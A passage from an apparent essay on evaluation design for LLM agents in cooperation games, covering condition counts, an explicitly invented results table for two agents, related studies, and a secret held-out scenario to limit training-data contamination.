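The agent averages 56 per cent on model A and 70 per cent on model B, so using the better model adds 14 points. It averages 66 per cent when it shares a model with its partners and 60 per cent when it doesn't. The tester shouldn't count that 6-point gain as skill at dealing with strangers.

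Four cases, two wordings and four pairings make 32 conditions. Running each condition 50 times takes 1,600 runs per agent and gives a comparison between the two wordings a margin of error of up to about 6 percentage points. That many runs would be practical for a few finalists, if not for every submission.

Reporting results separately can reveal differences between agents with the same average score. In this invented example, each row after the first changes one thing about the familiar strike.

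| Condition | Better choice | Agent P chooses it | Agent Q chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar strike | Strike | 90% | 90% |
| Retold as a pump repair | Repair | 88% | 50% |
| Very small pay rise | Work | 40% | 70% |
| Partners who never strike | Work | 50% | 70% |
| Partners on another model | Strike | 82% | 70% |

Both agents average 65 per cent over the four changed conditions, but their designers would need to fix different things. Agent P tends to cooperate whether or not it makes sense, while Agent Q responds more to the incentives but does worse when the story is unfamiliar. Testing the agents in all 32 conditions would also show whether two changes together cause problems that neither causes alone.

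Researchers have already built parts of such a test. Tewolde and colleagues tested their arrangements across different games and models, and Cobben and colleagues varied the wording. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) separately examined how models played with copies of themselves, with scripted partners and with another model. These studies mainly compare models, so a new contest would also have to compare scaffolds.

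To test agents in a new social situation, the organisers could publish four substrates and keep the fifth secret until the entrants had submitted their agents. The model might still have seen a similar situation in its training text. The models tested by Tewolde and colleagues did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text. The secret substrate's rules should therefore not resemble those of any famous game. The organisers could check this by giving the model half of the rules and seeing whether it can supply the rest.
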